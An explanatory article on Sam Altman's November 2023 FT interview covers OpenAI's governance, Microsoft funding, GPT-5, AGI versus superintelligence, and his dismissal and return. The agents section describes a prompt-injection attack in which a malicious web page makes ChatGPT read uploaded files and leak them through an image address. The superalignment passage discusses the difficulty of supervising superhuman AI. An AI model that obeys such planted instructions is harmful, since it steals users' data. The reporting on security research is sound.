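# Sam Altman's November 2023 Financial Times interview on superintelligence

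## Who gave the interview, and what was OpenAI at the time?

On 13 November 2023 the Financial Times (FT) published an interview by Madhumita Murgia with Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Altman expected to raise much more money from Microsoft and other investors, said he was working on "how to build superintelligence", and confirmed that OpenAI was developing GPT-5, its next major model. Four days later OpenAI's board dismissed him, but he had his job back within five days.

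The date comes from a same-day news story, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals new details about its AI development roadmap and fundraising plans* (2023). All quotations from the interview here come from news reports, not the FT's own page.

### Murgia and Altman

The FT had made Murgia its first artificial intelligence editor in February 2023, nine months before the interview. According to Tobitt (2023), in *FT creates AI editor role to lead coverage on new tech*, her job was to be the paper's lead correspondent on the business, companies, policy and science of AI. She had worked at the Telegraph and Wired UK before joining the FT in 2016, and then spent several years as its European technology correspondent. Her 2024 book *Code Dependent* is about the effects of AI on ordinary people in nine countries, according to SXSW London's *Madhumita Murgia*.

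Altman, then 38, had co-founded OpenAI in 2015 with Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others. He had earlier run Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that funds and trains start-ups. ChatGPT, released about a year before the interview, had made him the public face of the AI industry. OpenAI's best system at the time was GPT-4, a large language model released in March 2023. Large language models are trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language.

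### A charity that controlled a company

OpenAI started as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders hoped it would not be beholden to commercial interests, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. The nonprofit's tax filing for 2022 still described its purpose as AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, quotes this line and describes how OpenAI later dropped it.

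The problem was the cost of compute, the chips and computing time needed to train and run AI models. OpenAI (2019) explained that it would have to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff, far more than it had first planned, and that no existing legal form let it raise that much while keeping its mission first. So it set up a "capped-profit" company under the charity. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment, and the charity would own everything above that. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

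Several rules kept investors from controlling the company. The charity's board governed it. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company at one time, and those directors could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including any decision about paying investors. All investors and employees signed an agreement that the company's duty to OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". A notice to that effect appeared in a large purple box at the top of the paperwork.

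The founders chose this structure because they believed that the technology they were trying to build could do enormous harm, and that the right decision might one day ruin shareholders. OpenAI gave an example in 2019, when it said it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values to avoid a race in which safety came second, even if investors got nothing. A board elected by shareholders could hardly promise that. Confino (2023), in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, quotes the Charter's version of the principle: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity."

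TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes the full arrangement, which had more layers. The charity owned a management company, which controlled the capped-profit company, OpenAI Global, LLC. A holding company for the charity, employees and investors owned most of OpenAI Global, and Microsoft had "a minority economic interest". That phrase is more exact than "stake", because Microsoft had bought a limited share of future profits. Microsoft had no seat on the board.

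Most large technology companies concentrate power differently. At Meta and Google, special classes of voting shares leave the founders in charge. Three days before the FT interview, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, presented the contrast as a selling point. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* recounts that Smith asked a conference audience in Paris whether they would have more confidence in technology from a nonprofit or from a company "entirely controlled by one human being".

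On the day of the interview, the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Brockman, who chaired the board; and Sutskever, the chief scientist. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Three other directors had left earlier in 2023 and OpenAI had not replaced them, so four votes were now enough to dismiss the chief executive.

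Investors had no formal say in how OpenAI was run, but they had a good deal of influence because it could not operate without them. Karen Brenner of New York University's business school told Confino that investors in OpenAI "have a lot to say because they provide the capital", regardless of the governance documents. Confino noted that Microsoft could also withhold the computing that OpenAI's products ran on. The company had also changed internally. In 2019 it had about 100 employees and said it could do most good by developing new technology, "not commercial products". By 2023 it had some 770 employees and one of the most popular consumer products in the world. OPB's *How OpenAI’s origins explain the Sam Altman drama* (2023) describes two competing tribes among the staff, one loyal to the founding mission and the other to the usual Silicon Valley method of shipping products fast and cornering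 a market.

The structure described here no longer exists. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the charity has owned 26% of a more conventional company since October 2025, and Microsoft has owned about 27%.

### Microsoft's money

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and invested again in 2021. A third, much larger investment followed in January 2023. OpenAI (2023) called it a "multi-year, multi-billion dollar investment" and gave no figure. The widely cited figure of $10 billion came from press reports, including *It's raining money for ChatGPT company OpenAI* (Bass, 2023), which Bloomberg published on the day of the announcement. By November 2023, Microsoft's total investment was usually given as $13 billion.

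The terms of Microsoft's investment are even less clear. Fortune (2023) cited a report by the news site Semafor that, under terms then being negotiated, Microsoft would receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had earned back its investment, and would then hold 49% of the company. GeekWire, writing after the deal, could not confirm whether the final version included those terms. Microsoft did not disclose the financial details because it judged the investment immaterial to its business.

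SiliconANGLE's story on the interview put Microsoft's January investment at $10 billion "at a $29 billion valuation". The two figures often appear together, but the valuation may come from a different deal. Fortune traced it to a separate transaction, in which venture capitalists were offering to buy shares from OpenAI's employees and other insiders. Semafor, as cited by GeekWire, had attached the same valuation to the Microsoft deal. The safest reading is that $29 billion was roughly what investors thought OpenAI was worth in early 2023.

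In October Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was exploring another sale of existing shares, at a valuation of $86 billion, about three times its previous valuation. The money from such a sale goes to employees and early investors, not to the company. OpenAI could therefore be valued at $86 billion and still need cash for chips, which partly explains why Altman was talking to the Financial Times about Microsoft.

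One clause in the partnership gave the charity's board unusual power over Microsoft, whose licences covered only technology that came before artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to OpenAI's published account of its structure, quoted in Fortune (2024), the board would determine "when we've attained AGI". A great deal of money therefore depended on a term that nobody had defined precisely.

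### AGI and superintelligence

Definitions of AGI vary, but here it means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. An AGI could take over the work of a competent accountant or programmer. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks, including the people trying to supervise it.

OpenAI had more than one definition of AGI. Its Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because this definition concerns paid work, someone could in principle test whether a system meets it. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes it in arguing against the company's later restructuring. In a February 2023 post, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". Taken literally, this requires more than matching people, and there is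 no obvious way to test for it.

Coverage of the interview distinguished less carefully between AGI and superintelligence. The FT's headline used "superintelligence", but the line beneath it described software as intelligent as humans, which is AGI. MSPoweruser's *OpenAI wants Microsoft to back its human-like "superintelligence" project with more funds* combined the two ideas in its headline. Fox Business' *ChatGPT company OpenAI aiming for 'superintelligence,' as it seeks more Microsoft funding* used an IBM definition of AGI that requires "a self-aware consciousness", which neither of OpenAI's definitions mentions. A few paragraphs later, it quoted OpenAI's warning about superintelligence without distinguishing it from AGI. Gizmodo's *‘Magic Intelligence in the Sky’* gave the Charter's definition correctly but treated AGI as another name for "the singularity", a hypothetical point at which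 machines improve so fast that people can no longer predict or control what follows. SiliconANGLE was more careful, describing AGI as a hypothetical model that could perform a wide range of tasks, and learn new ones, on a par with humans.

Their mistake is partly understandable because Altman used both terms in the interview. But OpenAI had distinguished between the terms twice that year, both times with a warning about the stronger one.

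The first occasion was in May, when Altman, Brockman and Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They defined superintelligence as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI", and thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations of the day. Because they saw a possibility of existential risk, they proposed that the leading developers coordinate, perhaps by agreeing to limit how fast the abilities of the best models grow each year. They also wanted an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect and audit any project above a certain level of capability or compute. They called the technical problem of making a superintelligence safe "an open research question".

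They also explained why anyone should build something so dangerous. They said the benefits would be astonishing and that stopping it would be close to impossible, because the cost of building it was falling every year and more groups were trying. Preventing it, they argued, would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. The argument is convenient for a company that wants to build superintelligence, though that does not make it wrong. The post did little to define superintelligence, and The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* noted at the time that the three had not specified the term any further. All three were directors of OpenAI, and they thanked a fourth, Toner, in the acknowledgements, which is of some interest given what happened in November.

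The second statement, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), was blunter. In it, Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the company's work on alignment (getting AI systems to follow human intentions), wrote that superintelligence "could lead to the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". They believed it could arrive within the decade, although it seemed far off. In a footnote, they explained that they had chosen the term "superintelligence" over "AGI" "to stress a much higher capability level".

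They also admitted that nobody knew how to control such a system. The standard method at the time was to have people rate a model's answers and train it towards the ones they preferred. This works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones, which they could not reliably do for a system much smarter than themselves. Sutskever and Leike planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability to work on the problem, with other AI systems helping to judge its output. To test their methods, they would deliberately train some models to misbehave and see whether they could detect it. OpenAI promised the new team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years.

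OpenAI had publicly linked superintelligence to human extinction four months before Altman told the FT that he was working on how to build it.

### The FT's coverage and the dates

The interview appeared as the FT was turning to the same subject in a five-part podcast, *Superintelligent AI*, which Murgia presented with her colleague John Thornhill. The first episode covered how close anyone was to human-level AI and whether superintelligent AI threatened humanity's existence. Its guests disagreed. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, was worried, but Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, was not. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had been warning of the danger for more than two decades. The episode notes listed the Altman interview as further reading.

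That episode almost certainly came out on 14 November, the day after the interview. Its notes link to the interview and include an invitation to register for an FT summit on 15 and 16 November. A listing for the Financial Times' *Superintelligent AI* (2023) dates the second episode to 21 November, a week later. By then the reading list included the FT's account of OpenAI's "dramatic weekend".

*What to know about OpenAI after CEO Sam Altman's bombshell firing* (Axios, 2023) includes a photograph of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at the developer conference.

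- 1 November: Altman gives a talk in Cambridge, England.
- 6 November: OpenAI holds its first developer conference, in San Francisco, and Nadella joins Altman on stage.
- 13 November: the FT publishes Murgia's interview.
- 17 November: the board removes Altman, saying that he was "not consistently candid in his communications" with it.
- 21–22 November: Altman and OpenAI agree on his return, under a new initial board with Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, as chair.

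## What did Altman say about money, AGI and GPT-5?

Fox Business reported that Altman was focusing on research into "how to build superintelligence" and on getting the computing power for it. The quoted words, the best-known phrase in the interview, are Altman's, and the rest of the sentence is Fox Business's. It quoted no definition or date from him. Much of what people remember from the interview is likewise a few of Altman's words in a reporter's sentence, so it helps to distinguish his words from the reporter's.

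### Money and chips

Altman said the Microsoft partnership was "working really well", and he expected OpenAI "to raise a lot more over time" from Microsoft and other investors. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks More Funding for Artificial General Intelligence* has the fullest account of his remarks on funding. When the FT asked whether Microsoft would keep investing, he answered, "I'd hope so", and explained that there was "a lot of compute to build out between here and AGI" and that training expenses were "just huge".

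Several headlines presented this as an active request for funds. Altman may well have been making one, but in the quotations he expresses only an expectation and a hope, and doesn't mention an amount, a date or any current talks.

He also said that OpenAI was still unprofitable because of training costs. PYMNTS and SiliconANGLE both quote him as saying that "revenue growth had been good this year", though the tense suggests that the FT was paraphrasing him. He gave no figure, but SiliconANGLE cited the news site The Information, which put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $1.3 billion in October, up from $1 billion two months earlier and $28 million the year before.

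That is extraordinary growth, but the chips were expensive. Nvidia's H100, the best data-centre chip on the market, sold for about $40,000. A year's revenue at October's rate would have bought about 32,500 of them, with nothing left for staff or electricity. This is only an illustration of the scale of the cost, because OpenAI ran on Microsoft's data centres and did not have to buy all the chips itself.

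Chips were also in short supply. OpenAI had announced a version of GPT-4 that could handle 32,000 tokens (short pieces of text) at once, four times the usual number, but Fortune (2023) reported in June that few users had received it and that Altman blamed the lack of chips. He later told the FT that there had been a "brutal crunch", but that the first H100 chips had arrived and 2024 already looked better.

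Fundraising was part of the research plan because a developer has to pay for a training run before the model can earn anything. OpenAI had improved its models largely by making them bigger and training them on more data. Income from one model therefore had to help pay for a more expensive successor, so the company could grow quickly and still lose money for years. In Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the 'Core AI Subscription'*, Altman later recalled that after GPT-3, OpenAI was heading into "the world of billion-dollar models", which are hard to build "as a pure science experiment" unless you are something like a particle accelerator.

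Altman told the FT that the partnership would let each company profit when the other did well, "and everybody is happy". This was an optimistic description, given that every investor had agreed that OpenAI's mission came before their returns.

### One product

OpenAI had announced GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT, at its developer conference a week earlier, along with a store that would eventually share revenue with the makers of the most popular ones. Altman told the FT that the research lab, ChatGPT, the new store and the rest weren't really the product. He described them as channels into "our one single product, which is intelligence, magic intelligence in the sky".

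The Decoder article *OpenAI's big goal is "magic intelligence in the sky"* accepted Altman's account and described OpenAI's commercial side as a means to an end. The remark also suited a company that needed investors, because losses on ChatGPT look less worrying if ChatGPT is only a way of delivering something far more valuable.

Altman said the vision was to make AGI, "figure out how to make it safe and figure out the benefits". If he meant these steps in order, this would be alarming, since OpenAI would build a system as capable as people before asking how to control it.

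The sentence does not have to mean that, because Altman did not say "first" or "then", and people often begin a list of tasks with the main one. He told the FT that OpenAI was trying to get better at predicting a model's abilities before training it, for safety reasons. The Superalignment team's research was also safety work done before building.

But building did come first in a weaker sense. *Planning for AGI and beyond* had set out OpenAI's policy of releasing successively more powerful systems and gaining experience by operating them in the real world. Altman defended this approach in a talk at Cambridge on 1 November. He said that safety in theory was easy, and that the hard part was making a system both safe and useful to hundreds of millions of people, which meant working "in contact with reality".

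The case for this method is good, because nobody can foresee everything that so many people will do with a product. It is weakest for the most advanced systems, because experience with one system helps with a stronger one only if the two go wrong in similar ways and the stronger system's first serious failure is small enough to recover from. OpenAI could not count on either condition, since it had said in July that it did not know how to supervise systems much smarter than people. Altman still reasoned in much the same way three years later, accepting in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) that the challenge gets harder as models improve, "but we also have better tools to help us with it".

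### GPT-5 as a "guessing game"

The interview's most concrete news was that OpenAI "is also working on GPT-5", though the wording is again the FT's own, as quoted in Tangermann's *GPT-5 Is Officially on the Way, OpenAI CEO Says*. Altman gave no release date. He said the model would need more data than its predecessors, from public sources and from other organisations' private collections. OpenAI had just started a programme through which companies could contribute such data.

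"Working on" GPT-5 could describe any stage of development, but Altman's remarks suggest an early one. He said predicting the model's abilities was "a fun guessing game" until "we go train that model". Tangermann inferred that OpenAI had probably not started training, although it might already be collecting the data.

That fits what Altman had told developers the week before. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Altman says today's AI will be "quaint" by next year* (2023), he said OpenAI had "a lot" to work out before it could train a model it would call GPT-5, including difficult scientific problems. He said it also needed more computing power and that he could not guarantee success. The article also reports a rumour from Brian Roemmele, who had correctly leaked some of the conference's announcements. Roemmele claimed GPT-5 was already in training, would come out in early 2024 and had "a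 small degree of self-awareness". His claim about training is hard to reconcile with Altman's account.

Altman told the developers that GPT-3 was basically good only at writing text, GPT-3.5 was useful in five to eight categories of task, and GPT-4 worked reliably in dozens. His rough expectation was that GPT-5 would work for "most things you might want to build".

Altman told the FT that it was "important from a safety perspective to predict the capabilities". A developer that knows before training that a model will be able to write working malware can prepare safeguards or decide not to train it.

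Altman's colleague Brockman had sounded much more confident, saying that OpenAI was able to "precisely predict key capabilities" before training a model. Zvi Mowshowitz noted the conflict in *AI 38*, an issue of his weekly review of AI news. He accepted Yudkowsky's guess that Brockman was talking about predicting log loss and Altman about predicting new abilities.

Log loss measures how badly a language model predicts real text. For each token, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was one half, the loss is 0.69; if it was one quarter, the loss is 1.39. The model's score is the average over a large body of text, and lower is better. Developers had become good at forecasting this average, but it does not show whether a model will be able to find a bug in a program or plan a cyberattack. Those abilities matter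 far more for safety than the average does. Mowshowitz called Altman's version "helpful and clarifying" and Brockman's "perhaps technically correct but unhelpful and misleading".

### Agents

Altman was more definite about agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks as well as answer questions. OpenAI was developing agents that could make payments, send emails and file claims. "We will make these agents more and more powerful," he said, and their actions would become "more and more complex from here". He thought their business value would be "pretty good".

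Altman's phrase "from here" means that OpenAI would continue developing agents after GPTs. International Business Times' *OpenAI Seeks Additional Financial Support From Microsoft For ChatGPT 5* (2023) wrongly implied that the company had moved on, reporting that it had been developing agents "before the arrival of GPTs".

The Decoder and the other outlets that covered the interview said little about what could go wrong, but an example was circulating that week. *AI 38* quotes Johann Rehberger, who had found that a malicious web page could steal files a user had uploaded to ChatGPT. Instructions on the page made ChatGPT open the files with its code-running tool and add their contents to the web address of an image. When ChatGPT displayed the image, the contents went to the attacker's server. According to Rehberger, the root cause had been reported in April. The same kind of attacker could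 steal much more from an agent that can make payments.

### The missing piece

Altman thought AGI would require more than bigger language models. He called language models "one of the core pieces" and expected "a lot of other pieces on top". He valued language because it compresses information, which OpenAI had noticed while developing GPT-3. The Decoder summarised the largest missing piece as a basic understanding of things that would let a system produce knowledge new to humanity. Altman called this "the biggest thing to go work on".

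Altman compared the models of the time to a young Isaac Newton. ForkLog's *OpenAI chief outlines AGI plans and GPT-5 details* paraphrases him as saying that for a long time Newton was right to read more mathematics textbooks, talk to professors and solve problems, and that current models were at that stage. Eventually, Newton worked out things that no textbook contained.

This complicates the case for raising money, because if the biggest missing piece is an idea, buying chips cannot directly produce it. Chips can help build the core piece and test ideas about the others, but Altman does not say in the quotations how he would have divided the money between these uses.

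### How reporters read the interview

Most outlets treated the interview as business news. PYMNTS, Fox Business, International Business Times and Neowin put the search for funds in their headlines. Neowin's was *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman hopes he keeps getting Microsoft funds*. Tangermann led with GPT-5, and SiliconANGLE covered both GPT-5 and the funding.

Quartz's *What OpenAI's latest batch of chips says about the future of AI* drew the boldest conclusion, that the arrival of more H100s suggested OpenAI was getting closer to AGI. Altman had made the weaker claim that AGI would take a lot of compute and also ideas that nobody yet had. International Business Times wrote that the next generation of models would reason "just like humans", but none of Altman's quoted remarks include that prediction.

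Some researchers rejected this kind of talk. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist and former White House adviser, had told the financial news site TheStreet in September that fears of an out-of-control superintelligence were "a ploy by some" and "an actual belief by others", and had no science behind them. He wanted people to focus on harms that were already happening. TheStreet repeated his comments in an article on Altman's plans, which the Hermiston Herald published on 17 November as *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says that ChatGPT is not the way* (2023).

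The Decoder paid more attention to what was still missing for AGI. It presented Altman's remarks alongside the views of LeCun and several other researchers, who thought that language models could be part of a more capable system but that making them larger would never produce AGI.

### "We need another breakthrough"

Altman had gone further in Cambridge, where he accepted the Hawking Fellowship on behalf of OpenAI's team. Asked whether scaling up language models would lead to AGI, he said, "I think we need another breakthrough," according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman on AGI*. OpenAI would keep climbing its "current hill", whose peak was "still pretty far away", but he did not expect this to produce something he saw as critical to general intelligence. For example, he said that training a system to "clone the behavior of humans and human text" would not enable it to discover new physics, and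 he did not consider a system that could not do that a superintelligence.

Altman's answer is less clear than it sounds, because he was asked about AGI and replied about superintelligence. Yet the ability he described, discovering new physics, is one that human physicists have. He also said the missing abilities might emerge if OpenAI pushed language models "super far", though he doubted this would happen "within reason".

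Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry, was delighted by Altman's Cambridge remarks. In a 2022 essay he had suggested that deep learning, the technique behind language models, might be approaching a wall. He argued that scale was not everything, that models would keep inventing facts, and that AGI would need a new paradigm. Altman, Brockman and LeCun had mocked him. Marcus quoted the remarks in *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?* and wrote, "I couldn't have said it better." He dated the talk to 16 November, but TheStreet gives 1 November, and Altman was at a summit in California on the 16th.

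Altman agreed with Marcus that something new was necessary, but Marcus wanted the field to "stop climbing the hill we are on", and Altman had just promised to keep climbing. Marcus also mainly objected that neural networks sometimes apply what they have learned to new cases but never do so reliably, while Altman complained that they could not make discoveries.

LeCun's position lay between the two. By February 2023 he was calling language models an "off-ramp" on the highway to human-level AI. He took Altman's remark to mean that scaling was bringing diminishing returns for auto-regressive models, which generate each token from the ones before it. Unlike Marcus, he still wanted to build on deep learning, with different architectures and training goals.

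The main disagreement was over whether the missing ability could be added to a language model, as Altman told the FT, or needed a different foundation, as LeCun and Marcus thought. Investors' spending on GPT-5 would also bring AGI closer if Altman was right, but much of it would go into the wrong kind of system if LeCun or Marcus was.

OpenAI has since become more confident. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman says the question of how far text models can go has a definitive answer: "it is going to go to AGI". In Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), Marcus still expects AGI to come from something else. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that the dispute may matter less than it seems, because if scaling stopped working, the leading laboratories would try the alternatives they already had, and progress would resume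 after a few months of confusion.

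## Did the plans in the interview cause his removal?

The plans in the interview probably did not cause Altman's removal. The four directors who dismissed him were already discussing it in October, and the reasons they have given since are about whether they could believe him. The timing could suggest a connection, because Altman told the FT on a Monday that he expected to raise much more money and was working on superintelligence, and the directors, whose first duty was to humanity, dismissed him that Friday.

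### Five days in November

The FT's account of the weekend also ran in The Irish Times as *‘I’ve never seen anything like this’*. Late on Thursday 16 November, Sutskever told Altman that the board wanted to talk to him at noon the next day. Sutskever and the three outside directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, dismissed him on a video call minutes before they announced it. They had warned only Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, because she was to run the company in the meantime. Brockman lost the chairmanship the same day and resigned within hours.

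Microsoft and Thrive Capital, the two biggest investors, pressed the board to take Altman back. The directors refused and on Sunday night appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-game streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft. By the end of Monday, 97% of OpenAI's employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had helped dismiss Altman, joined the revolt and wrote that he deeply regretted "my participation in the board's actions" (Goudarzi, 2023, *A tale of two camps*). On Tuesday night Altman got his job back. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

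Through all of this the directors barely explained themselves, even to investors who had committed billions of dollars, so other people supplied the explanations.

### Who blamed the interview?

Hardly anyone seems to have linked the interview to Altman's removal. The FT's long account of that weekend never mentions the interview, though the paper had published it only days earlier and had an obvious interest in claiming a link.

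Writers looking for an ominous public remark quoted one Altman made at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in San Francisco, rather than the interview. On 16 November, he said there that he had been in the room four times when OpenAI pushed "the veil of ignorance back", most recently within the past couple of weeks. The Reuters story *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (Tong, Dastin and Hu, 2023) ends with this remark and the fact that the board fired him a day later. An Ars Technica article, excerpted in Slashdot's *What Exactly Happened At OpenAI?*, quoted it alongside rumours of an internal breakthrough.

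The directors would also have learned very little from the interview. Sutskever had signed OpenAI's post on superintelligence in May, and Toner had commented on it. Altman had discussed GPT-5 in public the week before, and the company had depended on Microsoft's money since 2019. If the directors removed him because of his plans, they must have objected to plans they had known about for months.

### The case for a clash over speed and money

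Many people thought the plans had caused his removal. The day after the dismissal, Fortune (2023) described a leading early theory that OpenAI's charitable origins had conflicted with its new position as a powerful technology company. The theory drew on a wider dispute in the industry between "accelerationists", who want to build AI fast, and "doomers", who fear it could end in catastrophe. In its headline, *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco*, the Daily Beast attributed the firing to the doomers' beliefs.

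Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported the best version of this theory in The Atlantic, after interviewing ten current and former employees. They called the dismissal "the culmination of a power struggle between the company's two ideological extremes". Hao told Hendrix (2023), in *The Saga at OpenAI*, how ChatGPT had driven the two sides apart. Staff who had joined to build products saw a huge success and wanted to launch more, while staff who feared the technology saw 100 million people using it in unexpected and sometimes abusive ways and wanted to slow down. Among the leadership, Altman and Brockman sided with the first group and Sutskever increasingly with the second.

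Willison (2023), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the article strongly supported the theory that the dismissal came from a disagreement over speed and safety. Hao was more cautious about her own reporting. When Hendrix asked whether the reason was still unknown, she replied, "We have no idea, absolutely no idea." Ten interviews with employees are good evidence that the staff were divided, but much weaker evidence of why four directors voted as they did. Only one of those directors worked at the company.

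The division was also less clear than the labels suggest. Steven Levy of Wired, quoted in The Week's *How OpenAI went from an altruistic nonprofit to typical Big Tech startup*, noted that OpenAI expected to learn how to control AI from its product launches, as well as make money from them. Altman had just defended fast releases at Cambridge on safety grounds.

The New York Times reported that Sutskever, a board member, was increasingly alarmed about the technology's risks and thought Altman was paying them too little attention. Bloomberg's *Sam Altman was fundraising in the Middle East* (Ludlow and Vance, 2023) cited a person familiar with the matter who said that Altman and the board had differed over AI safety, the speed of development and the commercialisation of the company. The Bloomberg report is the most direct evidence for the theory, but it relies on one anonymous person for this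 claim, and a board can disagree with its chief executive about all of these things without firing him over them.

Ludlow and Vance's main news was that, in the weeks before his dismissal, Altman had travelled to the Middle East to raise money for a new company, code-named Tigris, that would design AI chips to compete with Nvidia's. He was also seeking money for a hardware device he was developing with Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief. He wanted tens of billions of dollars for these ventures and had spoken to SoftBank, Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investor. SoftBank and others had hoped to buy OpenAI shares in the planned sale at an $86 billion valuation, but they went on a waiting list. Meanwhile, Altman urged investors to consider his new ventures.

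Tigris would have been a separate company, whereas the fundraising in the interview was for OpenAI itself. Tigris might have lowered OpenAI's costs, but it gave Altman interests that could conflict with OpenAI's. He complained to the FT about the shortage of chips, but none of his quoted remarks mention a plan to make them. Semafor's *Sam Altman was raising a VC fund when OpenAI fired him* reported another project, a venture-capital fund, and said it was unclear whether his investments had anything to do with the dismissal.

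The most dramatic explanation came on 22 November, when Tong and colleagues reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. Reuters had two anonymous sources for the letter. One said that Murati had mentioned a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star") to employees and told them that the board had received a letter. Given vast computing resources, the new model could solve certain mathematical problems, though only at the level of grade-school pupils. One source said the results had made researchers very optimistic about the model's future.

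Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify what Q* could do. Its sources called the letter one factor in a longer list of grievances. OODA Loop, a technology news site, excerpted a version of the story in which the list included worries about selling advances before understanding the consequences. Those worries support the theory about speed better than Q* does, because Toner later denied that a technical advance had frightened the board.

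### The case for lost trust

The board gave its reason on the first day, in an announcement that OpenAI (2023) published. It said that Altman had not been consistently candid with the board, "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". Early coverage concentrated on the accusation of dishonesty and mostly ignored this last clause, which explains why the alleged dishonesty mattered. OpenAI's structure relied on a few part-time directors being able to overrule the company, and they could hardly do that without knowing what it was doing.

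The FT's source, who had direct knowledge of the board's thinking, gave much the same explanation. No single big problem lay behind the decision, according to this source, but the directors had come to feel that they "couldn't believe what Sam told them". Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the decision was due to a breakdown in communication and had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. However, Lightcap was not a director, and he was trying to calm a company whose employees were threatening to leave.

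When Toner left the board, she wrote that the decision to remove Altman was about the board's ability to supervise the company and that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, quotes this denial and reports that Toner told the Wall Street Journal the issue was trust, not AI safety.

Toner had a reason to play down safety. Vinod Khosla, an early investor, had blamed the dismissal on the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'", a movement to which Toner and McCauley had ties and which regards AI as one of the gravest threats to humanity's future. If she had said the board was trying to slow OpenAI down, she would have confirmed Khosla's account. But she could have presented a slowdown as loyalty to the charity's mission, and she was willing to defend much less popular ideas, including that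 even the destruction of OpenAI might be consistent with that mission.

On a podcast in May 2024, Toner said Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied outright (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, Fortune). By her account, the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. She said Altman had an innocent-sounding explanation each time they raised a concern, and it took them years to stop believing him.

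The last episode she described began in October 2023, when she co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's, a rival company. She said Altman responded by lying to other directors to get her off the board, when they were already "talking pretty seriously about whether we needed to fire him". The Star's *OpenAI’s Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* gives her account some support. It cites people familiar with the negotiations over his return, who said he had offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting directors' views while lobbying for a colleague's removal.

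Toner also said that two executives had told the board about "psychological abuse" and sent screenshots to support their complaints. ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup* reports her claim that Altman had repeatedly misinformed the board about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked.

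This last claim shows why "trust, not safety" is too simple, because a director with no objection to a model can still object to being misled about how the company tested it.

OpenAI answered Toner by citing an investigation it had already commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale, which had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust. WilmerHale concluded that worries about the safety or security of OpenAI's products had not driven the directors' decision, and neither had worries about how fast it was developing them, about its finances or about what it had told investors, customers and business partners. That conclusion, if correct, rules out nearly every version of the theory that Altman's plans led to his removal.

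WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its broad discretion and that its public statement accurately described its reasons for removing Altman. The summary therefore does not clear him of the charge of lacking candour. His supporters could still point to WilmerHale's conclusion that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and to its criticism of the directors for acting quickly without giving him a chance to respond.

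Outsiders cannot check the review because OpenAI published only a summary (OODA Loop, 2024). Fortune (2024) complained that the summary did little more than absolve the board for firing Altman while also concluding that it should not have done so. That overstates the second finding, but the complaint is fair, since the summary gives no example of anything Altman told the board. It also does not explain how WilmerHale separated concerns about safety from concerns about what Altman had said about safety. OpenAI also had good commercial reasons to assure customers and investors that its products and finances were not the problem.

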